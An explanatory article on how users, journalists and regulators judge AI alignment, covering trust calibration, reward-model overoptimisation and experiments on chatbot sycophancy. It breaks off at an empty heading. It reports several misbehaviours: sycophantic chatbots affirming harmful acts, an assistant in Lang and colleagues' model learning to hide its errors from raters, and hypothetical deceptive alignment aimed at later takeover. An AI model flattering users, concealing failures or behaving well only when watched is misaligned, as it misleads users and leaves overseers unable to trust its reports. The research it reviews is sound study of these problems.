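# Perceived and actual alignment: how users, journalists and regulators judge AI systems, and how the systems behave

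## What it means for an AI system to seem aligned and to be aligned

People judge an AI system by the part of its behaviour they see, so their judgment can differ from how it behaves overall. In spring 2025, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues asked students and staff at a German university about a chatbot that carried the university's logo and colours but ran on other organisations' models (*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, 2025). The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more (3.60 against 3.08 on a five-point scale) and reported fewer made-up facts from it (3.23 against 3.85). The researchers also gave both systems, each running OpenAI's GPT-4o, 50 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. The university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19.

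A gap of six answers in fifty can easily come from chance, and the university's chatbot did slightly better on a larger test of spotting made-up answers (72 per cent right against 70). So the measurements do not show that it is the worse system, but they do not support the users' belief that it was more truthful either. These people used ChatGPT more often, and for more private purposes, so they may have believed this because they ran into more errors there. They had better grounds for worrying much less about privacy with the university's chatbot, because the university kept their chats out of model training.

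Researchers call an AI system aligned when it does what its developers and users intend. *Actual alignment* is how far the system does this across situations, including when nobody is watching. *Perceived alignment* is how far a user, journalist, regulator or other judge believes it does, so it can vary from one judge to another. Many researchers in this area use the broader term trustworthiness, which covers competence as well as intention. Competence and intention are hard to tell apart from outside. A chatbot may invent a reference because it lacks the knowledge or because its training rewarded confident answers, and the reader can't tell which from the reference alone.

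### Why actual alignment is an estimate

Nobody observes actual alignment directly. Tests cover only the situations that testers thought of, and deployment records cover only what somebody logged and later read. Behaviour in unwatched situations is the hardest to sample, and some models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. "Actual alignment" therefore always means alignment judged on the best evidence so far, and what counts as best depends on the kind of study.

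In experiments on people, researchers usually fix the right answer beforehand, or run the model and compare its behaviour with what the participants expected. Opinion surveys measure only perception, so anyone who wants to call the public right or wrong needs separate evidence of how the systems behave. A demonstration, meaning one or a few chosen runs shown to an audience, establishes that a behaviour can happen but not how often. A behavioural evaluation estimates how often it happens from a planned set of runs that testers score against a written rule. With deployed systems, what the system did is compared with what its developer and users had authorised. A news story should be checked against the log, paper or filing it is based on, and a regulator's decision should be checked against the legal requirement and any evidence about the system that came out afterwards.

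### The two errors

Setting belief against behaviour gives four combinations.

| | The system is aligned | The system is not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge believes it is aligned** | Warranted trust | False reassurance |
| **The judge believes it is not aligned** | False alarm | Warranted distrust |

*False reassurance* means judging a system to be better behaved than it is, and *false alarm* means judging it to be worse. People who overrate a system stop checking it, and people who underrate it reject good answers. The table is a simplification, since alignment comes in degrees and a system can behave well in one kind of task and badly in another.

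A single serious incident can expose false reassurance. To establish that an alarm was false, someone has to show either that the original report was flawed or that the system behaved well over a long period, and fewer people have a reason to do that work.

### What each judge can see

Users see only their own conversations, which are first-hand evidence but a very small sample. Suppose a chatbot does something harmful in one conversation out of ten thousand, at random. A user who has five hundred conversations has about a 95 per cent chance of never seeing it, but across a hundred million conversations it will happen about ten thousand times. The user's good opinion is reasonable, but it gives other people almost no information about how the chatbot behaves overall.

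Journalists see what companies disclose and what users, researchers and insiders pass on. A transcript usually reaches a newsroom because somebody found it striking, so it is decent evidence that something happened but poor evidence of how often it happens. Regulators mostly read documents, many of which the developer wrote. Some can demand more, and some public bodies run their own tests, with whatever access the developer grants or the law requires. The developer sees more than any of these groups, but it also gains the most from a favourable verdict.

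### From behaviour to judgment: the Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe how people get from evidence about an AI system to an opinion of it. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model draws on research into how people judge each other's personalities. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. The model treats a judgment of an AI system as the same sort of inference.

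It begins with *actual trustworthiness*, which depends on both the system's characteristics and the standards of the person judging it. It compares those standards to a list of requirements, and actual trustworthiness is how the list would look if someone could check every item perfectly. Suppose a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin each want a skin-cancer detector to be right 90 per cent of the time on skin like theirs. If it is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, it meets the first patient's standard but not the second's.

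No judge can check the list perfectly, so judges rely on *cues*, which are anything they can observe and take as a sign of trustworthiness, such as an error rate, a fluent answer, a company logo or a colleague's recommendation. On the system's side, a cue's relevance and availability matter. Relevance is how closely the cue tracks the quality being judged. A test result on the task at hand tracks it well, but a human-like manner may not track it at all, because a designer can give that manner to any system, however poor. Availability is whether the judge can observe the cue. The quality of the training data may be highly relevant, but most users have no access to it.

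The judge then has to *detect* the cue and *use* it properly. Hurried readers may miss information behind a faint link, even though it is available. Using a cue properly means giving it the weight it deserves, and Schlicker and colleagues collect evidence from earlier research that people often fail to do this. Lay people tend to give a handful of their own experiences more weight than large-scale test results. Errors also count for more when people first use a system than the same errors do later. The result is *perceived trustworthiness*, the judge's own copy of the list, with some items ticked, some crossed out and some still blank.

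A failure at any of these steps can make the judgment wrong, even if the judge is not at fault. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish accurate judgments from justified ones. Someone may find every available cue, weigh each sensibly and still misjudge the system because the cue that mattered was unavailable. Much false reassurance could arise this way, and educating users better would not prevent it.

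The model offers a plausible explanation for the findings at the German university. The logo was always in view but had no bearing on how often GPT-4o invents things. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) uses the term "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" for cues that sway people without reflecting a system's qualities. The warning about false information was a relevant cue, but it appeared on the university's login page and not in the chat, whereas ChatGPT showed its warning under the text box. Hannig and colleagues offer this explanation as an interpretation. They did not vary the logo or the warning, so their survey cannot show which of them mattered, if either did.

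Most people also rely on other people's judgments. For example, a developer tests a system and publishes a figure, a certifier issues a label based on that figure, and a manager buys the product because of the label. Schlicker and colleagues call signals such as the figure and the label secondary cues, and each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. A certifier may receive a system's overall accuracy but not the number of real cases it missed, because the developer saw no need to include it. Secondary cues can also be fraudulent, as Volkswagen's emissions data were.

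The model is conceptual, and the paper contains no data. It acknowledges that people may be unable to say what their standards are or which cues influenced them, which makes the model hard to test. *Trustworthy enough?*, by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues, is a first application of the model and offers modest support. It studied how people assessed medical agents built on language models. Participants' judgments varied widely, and the researchers traced the variation to differences in people's standards, their informal theories about the technology and how they used cues. Third-party involvement in developing and testing the system also mattered a lot.

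If actual trustworthiness is relative to each judge, as in the model, two people can disagree about a system and both be right. The definition of actual alignment reduces the room for such disagreement by using what developers and users intend as the standard, but some remains because developers and users sometimes want different things. A user who calls a chatbot misaligned because it refuses a request that its developer meant it to refuse has perceived the behaviour correctly but disagrees with the developer about what the system should do. This disagreement should not be counted as a false alarm.

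### Training on human approval, sycophancy and system cards

Training affects the cues that users receive from a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then make it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores answers. In the standard formulation, if answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Many developers now add ratings from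 other AI models and automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. Human raters judge answers from cues, as users do, so their ratings record what they thought of an answer.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. A chatbot is sycophantic when it praises a weak business plan, or drops a correct answer because the user objects. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was sycophantic. In the model of cues above, agreement is a cue that every user detects but that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Unlike a logo, this cue is itself the misbehaviour, so users may feel well served because the system is failing them.

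Outsiders get much of their information from the *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks at release. It is a secondary cue in Schlicker and colleagues' sense, and often the richest one available, since it may contain test results that no user could gather alone. But the developer chose the tests, ran many of them and has a product to sell. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, argues that when customers trust a product too much, correcting them would require the seller to publish information that lowers sales. This incentive does not show that any particular system card misleads, but it gives readers reason to ask who else has run the tests.

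### Calibrated trust

Long before chatbots, engineers worried that people trusted machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, industrial controls and similar equipment, and defines calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's abilities justify, can lead to misuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People can also trust a machine less than its abilities justify, which the paper calls distrust, and this can lead to disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

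*Calibrated trust* in an AI system is trust that rises and falls with how the system actually behaves. Besides the right average level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that trust should change noticeably when the machine's capability does. A person who trusts every chatbot moderately may be about right on average and still be unable to tell a good one from a bad one. Lee and See also ask for specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions. For example, the university's users had a reason to prefer its chatbot for privacy but no comparable reason to prefer it for factual accuracy.

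Later writers have found the term ambiguous. Schlicker and colleagues count three meanings: an accurate opinion of the system, a level of trust that matches some property such as accuracy, and correct decisions about when to follow its advice. A person can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. It defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will do well overall but will over-rely on it every time it is wrong. Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a count of how often the person agreed with the system would reveal this over-reliance.

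### How often researchers measure both sides

To find out whether perceived and actual alignment differ, researchers have to measure both together. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that this is uncommon. Their scoping review, a survey of what a field has studied and how, appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in a journal in March 2026. They began with 241 papers from two AI ethics conferences that used the word "trustworthiness", and kept the 43 that measured it or otherwise applied it. Of these, 34 gave no explicit verification or validation. The reviewers judge that the field confuses trust with trustworthiness and still lacks a practical, quantitative way to compare actual and perceived trustworthiness.

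They did not count the papers that measure both, but none of the nine papers they list under technical measures such as precision also appears under users' ratings or reliance. Their sample is narrow, covering two conferences and one keyword, and research on reliance gives a somewhat better picture. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that scored people's acceptance of AI advice against whether the advice was correct. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. These experiments measure both the users and the system, but they assess the system only by whether its recommendations on set tasks are right, which shows little about how it behaves when nobody is checking.

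## Why optimising for approval can separate appearance from behaviour

The raters who help to train a chatbot judge answers from cues, so an answer can earn a high rating by being good or by looking good. Even when raters are careful and their ratings are right on average, the top-rated answer will tend to look better than it is. Developers who choose between versions of a model by user votes face the same problem, and so do buyers who choose by reputation.

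### Picking the best-rated answer

Suppose that the approval an answer gets, A, is the sum of its real quality, Q, and the extra impression it makes, S:

A = Q + S

Impression covers a confident tone, flattery, tidy formatting and luck with the rater. We assume that quality (Q) and impression (S) have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero and are independent, so an answer's quality does not help predict the impression it makes. Answers of any given quality then receive, on average, exactly the approval they deserve.

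This changes once someone looks only at answers with high scores. For normal variables, the best estimate of Q from A is a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of Q and A divided by the variance of A. With Q and S independent, the covariance is σQ² and the variance is σQ² + σS², where σQ and σS are the standard deviations of quality and impression. So the expected quality of an answer with approval A is

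E[Q | A] = A · σQ² / (σQ² + σS²)

If quality and impression vary equally, half of any high score is impression.

Suppose someone generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With σQ = σS = 1, approval has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner scores about 3.55 on average, of which half, about 1.77, is quality and the rest is impression. Raising σS to 2 increases the standard deviation of approval to √5 and the winner's average score to about 5.61, but lowers the quality part to about 1.12, a fifth of the total.

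Selection still helps in both cases, because a random answer has an expected quality of zero. But it helps less than it appears to, and less than picking by quality directly, which would give 2.51. Choosing from more answers widens the gap between score and quality. With σQ = σS = 1, the best of 10,000 answers scores about 5.45, and quality and impression have each risen from 1.77 to 2.72.

Statisticians call this effect the optimiser's curse. It is also the mildest version of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest version to beat, since a judge can use probability theory to correct for it, although the calculation is often infeasible. In the example above, the judge can correct the scores by halving them all, but their order stays the same, so the same answer wins. The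 correction makes the judge's opinion of that answer accurate without getting the judge a better answer.

### When quality and impression are related

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. Careful answers may also be well written, which makes the correlation between quality and impression positive. It is negative if good answers tend to contain things that people dislike reading, such as an admission of failure or a correction of the user. With a correlation of ρ, the slope becomes (σQ² + ρσQσS) / (σQ² + σS² + 2ρσQσS). The best of 100 answers with σQ = 1 and σS = 2 then looks like this:

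| Correlation between quality and impression | Winner's approval | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.63 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| −0.5 | 4.34 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 3.55 | −0.89 |

At −0.5, picking by approval is no better than picking at random, and below −0.5 it is worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies cases by what happens to the goal as the measure keeps rising. Under its definitions, the cases at 0 and 0.5 involve no Goodhart effect, because expected quality keeps rising with approval. The case at −0.75 is the strong form, in which the goal falls toward its minimum.

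The normal distribution also matters. Suppose one answer in fifty contains a trick that adds ten points of impression, whatever the answer's quality. A batch of 100 answers will include at least one such answer about 87 per cent of the time, and when it does, one of them will almost certainly win. The selection is then effectively between two or three answers, and the quality of the other 97 or so has no effect on the result.

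Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same formula and then tested whether it describes reward models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of one large reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell, whereas independent noise alone would only have made it rise more slowly than the smaller model's score. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved the output from that of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance.

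Gao and colleagues' explanation is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the damage. The result does not directly show whether raters approve of the right things, because the gold standard was itself a model of human ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out another source of error, labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

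The same rise and fall occurs outside language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that it is common when a system optimises a stand-in for the true reward, and proves that stopping early can prevent the fall if the developer knows a limit on how far the stand-in and the true reward diverge. A developer who has only the ratings does not know that limit, and stopping early may also miss real improvement.

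It is less clear how far these mechanisms explain sycophancy in real chatbots. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how rater comparisons that favour agreement can produce a reward model that scores agreement highly, and then a chatbot that agrees more after training than before. But it describes the earlier evidence for this amplification as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

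### Raters who see only part of the outcome

In the selection argument, impression is just noise in the rating, but when an AI system acts as well as talks, its actions can determine what the rater sees. For example, a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands while the user reads only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in this situation. The rater in its model is fairly sensible. They look at the visible part, form a belief about what probably happened, and score the outcome they expect given that belief. Training then treats the score as if the rater had seen everything.

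Their main example is an assistant that has to install two programs while the rater reads only the log. The first installation succeeds. For the second, the assistant can run the normal command, which logs any error, run it with an added instruction that discards error messages, or not try at all. A log with no mention of the second program can therefore mean that the assistant never tried, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

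A failed installation costs five points, and hiding the failure costs a further r points, since people dislike concealment. A rater who sees an error message deducts five. A rater who sees nothing, and thinks there is a probability p that the assistant hid a failure, deducts p(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore earns a better rating than showing them whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 5, the threshold for suspicion is one half. A rater who suspects concealment 30 per cent of the time deducts three points for silence and five for an honest error message, although the hidden failure warrants a deduction of ten. Training on these ratings produces an assistant that hides its errors. If people don't mind concealment at all (r = 0), the threshold is 1, and suspicion short of certainty doesn't prevent the assistant from learning to hide errors.

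Making the rater more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the second installation will probably fail, so the assistant does best to skip it. If the rater's suspicion is above the threshold, the rater marks the assistant down so heavily for a log that doesn't mention the installation, even though nothing was hidden, that the assistant gets better ratings for attempting it and letting the log show the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*.

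They also prove that at least one of the two must occur. Overestimation is the average amount by which ratings exceed the true value, with all other cases counted as zero. Underestimation is the average amount by which ratings fall short, counted the same way. The average rating minus the average true value therefore equals overestimation minus underestimation. If the behaviour raters like best is not the behaviour that is really best, it has a higher average rating and a lower average true value than the best behaviour, so the difference between rating and value is larger. Overestimation must then be higher, underestimation lower, or both.

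The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a log determined entirely by what happened. In small simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. Lang and colleagues also tried adding information about what the rater could see to the training process. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, but it requires knowing what the rater believes on seeing each log, which nobody knows for a real workforce of raters. An experiment by Wen and colleagues with human raters who were short of time, described in a later section, suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy examples.

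### Deceptive alignment

The effects described so far can occur without any intent to mislead. Lang and colleagues count hiding errors as deception because it systematically causes false beliefs, but it doesn't require the assistant to have any concept of a rater. Training made the error-hiding command more likely because using it led to higher ratings. Sycophancy can arise in the same way.

*Deceptive alignment* is a separate, hypothetical scenario that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. A deceptively aligned system leads people to believe that it is aligned while it plans a later takeover. To do this, it would need to have an aim of its own beyond the current task, understand that people are training or testing it, and expect that behaving well now will leave it freer to pursue that aim later. Gao and colleagues judged the language models in their study too weak to manipulate a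 reward model on purpose, but thought it entirely plausible that later systems could.

Showing raters the full record of the installation would remove the reward for hiding errors, but it would do little against a deceptively aligned system, which would install the software properly and report honestly for as long as it expected people to check. Its work during training would be as good as it looked, but people would be mistaken to assume that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

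This also makes the idea hard to test. Aligned and deceptively aligned systems would both be expected to behave well under observation, so a good record there is weak evidence against deceptive alignment and no evidence for it. Anyone who suspects a particular system needs further evidence, such as behaviour that changes when the system detects signs that nobody is watching. If a chatbot flatters people whether or not it is observed, the simpler explanation is that flattery earned good ratings.

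### Judges who expect flattery

All these arguments assume that judges mostly take appearances at face value, but judges often don't. People discount what estate agents say about a house, and they could do the same with a chatbot. Even in Lang and colleagues' model, a rater who knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly would give ratings that were right on average, though Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

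*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) models a less demanding version. Two people's estimates of an unknown quantity, such as how much the stock market will rise next year, differ by Δμ. The chatbot has imperfect information, s, about the answer. It balances siding with the user against reporting this information accurately, so it tells the person with the higher estimate s + β and the other person s − β, where β is its level of sycophancy. The users can't observe β, but they know its average, β̄, and how much it varies.

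A rational user takes the expected flattery off the message and then combines what remains with their own opinion, giving the message a weight of

w = σu² / (σu² + σa² + σβ²)

Here σu² is the user's uncertainty about their own opinion, σa² is the error in the chatbot's information and σβ² is the variability of its flattery. After the advice, the distance between the two people's choices changes by

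w · [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Suppose the two users start four points apart and w is one half. If the chatbot flatters them exactly as much as they expect, they end up two points closer, whether the flattery is slight or extreme. If it flatters them by one point more than they expect, they end up only one point closer. They end up further apart than they started only if the flattery exceeds their expectations by more than two points, half the original distance. The result is the same for naive users, who expect less flattery than chatbots usually give, as for users who meet an unusually sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, described in the next section, fits this account.

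The model shows that slanted advice need not mislead users who discount it, but it assumes that users know a lot. Discounting also makes them lose some of the useful advice. The variability of the flattery is in the denominator of w, so users who can't tell how much a chatbot is flattering them this time have to give all its advice less weight.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled into confident false beliefs much less often than users who did not, at every level of sycophancy. Informed users still spiralled sometimes, but their rate fell again at the highest levels, because flattery that frequent is easy to spot.

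In the model, flattery is also an amount added to the message, which the user can subtract. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a chatbot that flatters by choosing which true examples to show. In their game, people guess the rule behind a set of numbers, such as 2-4-6. When a player guesses "increases by two", the chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, that all the numbers are even. A player who takes the examples for a fair sample grows more confident with each one. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such players, beliefs come no closer to the truth.

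Of the people who played with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who received random sets of even numbers. A player who noticed the chatbot's bias towards confirming examples could avoid becoming overconfident, but would still need another source of evidence, because discounting an example such as 8-10-12 does not reveal the missing counterexample.

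### What happens when users stop checking

Discounting works only if somebody knows how the system behaves, and finding out takes effort. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study who makes that effort and how developers respond. They define trusting a system as checking it less often.

In their game, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer offers either a safe system, which costs extra to make, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. Some users always adopt the system without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using the system once they find it unsafe. A fourth type checks every round until the system has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth instead checks less after a run of unsafe results. Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies earn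 more.

In one set of their simulations, the developer earns 4 points per round when someone uses its system, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. The developer's average earnings per round are then:

| | User never checks | User checks every round |
|---|---|---|
| Developer offers a safe system | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Developer offers an unsafe system | 3.9 | 0.39 |

A developer who cuts corners gains 0.4 points a round from a user who never checks, but loses more than 3 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. A fairly small number of checkers can therefore protect everyone. On these figures, an unsafe system benefits the developer only when more than about 89 per cent of users never check, assuming every user is one of these two types.

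Each user would rather leave the checking to others. A safe system is worth 4 points a round to a user who never checks, and less to one who always does, because each check uses up points. While developers offer safe systems, users who don't check therefore do better, and other users copy them. Once too few users check, developers switch to unsafe systems. Users who never check then lose 0.8 points a round, and would do better to stop using the technology.

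In the simulation, developers' behaviour depended on how many points a user lost by checking a system. When the loss was small, developers settled on safe systems, even though the penalty for unsafe ones was too small to deter them by itself. When a check took 0.5 points, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At 1 point, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to the user, developers switched to unsafe systems and most users left. Safety held up better in a second kind of simulation, where users learned by trial and error from their own results, because they occasionally experimented and so continued to do some checking. There, safety survived when a check took 1 point but broke down at 2.

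Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, developers can stay safe while everyone adopts their systems without checking. If unsafe systems harm their users, developers can end up offering unsafe systems that nobody uses. If the penalty is too small and unsafe systems still leave users better off than having none, everyone may go on using unsafe systems. In this third outcome, no user gains by giving the systems up, and if users believe the systems are safe, their false reassurance is stable.

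Among other simplifications, the game gives all users the same costs, represents regulators only as a penalty, and applies that penalty to an unsafe system in use whether or not anyone has checked it. The most important simplification for perceived alignment is that a check always reveals whether the system is safe. Real users who check a chatbot see another answer, a log or a test score, and these are open to the problems that Lang and colleagues describe. If a check shows only how safe a system looks, a developer can keep its customers by making the system look safer, and more checking may strengthen the incentive to do so.

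## Experiments on flattery, agreement and trust

Sycophancy causes false reassurance only if people take agreement as a sign that a system is trustworthy. Users who discount flattery, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, may trust an agreeable chatbot no more than a blunt one. Since 2024, several research groups have tested this by having people talk to chatbots that differ in how much they agree. In some experiments people trusted the more agreeable chatbot more, while in others they trusted it less or about as much as an ordinary one. The researchers chose different comparison groups, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

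### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often ordinary models affirm what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, counting only replies that took a clear side. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed users' actions 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. They also affirmed 47 per cent of statements describing harmful, dishonest or otherwise problematic acts.

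The approval was often subtle. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Newer models still tend to side with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages about decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. They found that every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

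Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. They read either a reply from GPT-4o that took their side or a rewritten reply that agreed with the human verdict. One experiment (804 people) also compared a warm, human-like style with a machine-like one. In the other (801 people), the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

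In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o but with different instructions. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

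The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were when the chatbot took the user's side than when it did not. Performance trust is the belief that the chatbot is capable and dependable, and moral trust is the belief that it has integrity.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
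| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to return to the chatbot | +13% | +13% |

The experiment that varied the supposed author gave similar results, and rated quality rose by 15 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

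The increases in trust are consistent but modest, at a little under half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chat. It is unclear whether agreement raised trust, condemnation lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and explain that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. Their sycophantic chatbot affirmed users about as often as commercial models did in the same conversations, so the live experiment comes close to comparing an ordinary chatbot with an unusually harsh one.

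The university's article also reported that participants found both types of chatbot objective at the same rate, and suggested that users could not tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from participants' written comments rather than a rating scale. Cheng and colleagues searched the comments for remarks that the chatbot was objective, fair or unbiased, and found them in 7 per cent of comments on the sycophantic version and 8 per cent of comments on the critical one. More than nine in ten participants did not raise the subject, so their views on it are unknown. Both versions had been instructed to take a side, so neither was objective, but the comments do show that some participants praised the objectivity of a chatbot set up to approve of them.

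### Seeing bias only in disagreement

Experiments on political arguments provide clearer evidence about perceived bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their views on a subject such as gun control and how certain they were. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them.

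People preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a disagreeable one, and they saw the sycophantic one as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. A brief conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a conversation with the disagreeable one made them less so.

Participants saw no bias in the sycophantic chatbot, which was false reassurance. Rathje and colleagues traced its effect on attitudes to a one-sided selection of facts, which an unbiased source would avoid. Participants saw strong bias in the disagreeable chatbot and were partly right, since a chatbot that has to argue against the user is slanted too. Their mistake was to see such a large difference in bias between two chatbots with opposite instructions. This suggests that they treated agreement with their own views as a sign of fairness. If people do the same when a chatbot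 disagrees because the facts are against them, they will raise a false alarm about an honest system.

The experiments also found that validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, while the one-sided facts explained the shift in their attitudes. A chatbot could therefore have either effect without the other.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' study lacked. Because language models tend to validate users by default, the researchers had GPT-4o write each reply and then used a second pass to remove any remaining affirming language.

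In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot received higher ratings for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), recognising users' strengths (0.73) and giving them certainty about what to do (0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (0.07).

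A longer study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers picked topics on which the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They did not become more certain of their views. They felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

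By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than the neutral chatbot's users were (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across a very large number of users.

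In a separate study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

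These reasons make it harder to interpret the preference as misplaced trust, because people can enjoy flattery without relying on the flatterer for advice. At least some participants recognised that a chatbot that challenged them was more objective, unlike the typical participant in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. But the longer study suggests that enjoyment can affect reliance, since people who felt understood became more willing to bring their problems to the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the flattering chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the neutral chatbot's.

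### AI advice compared with no advice

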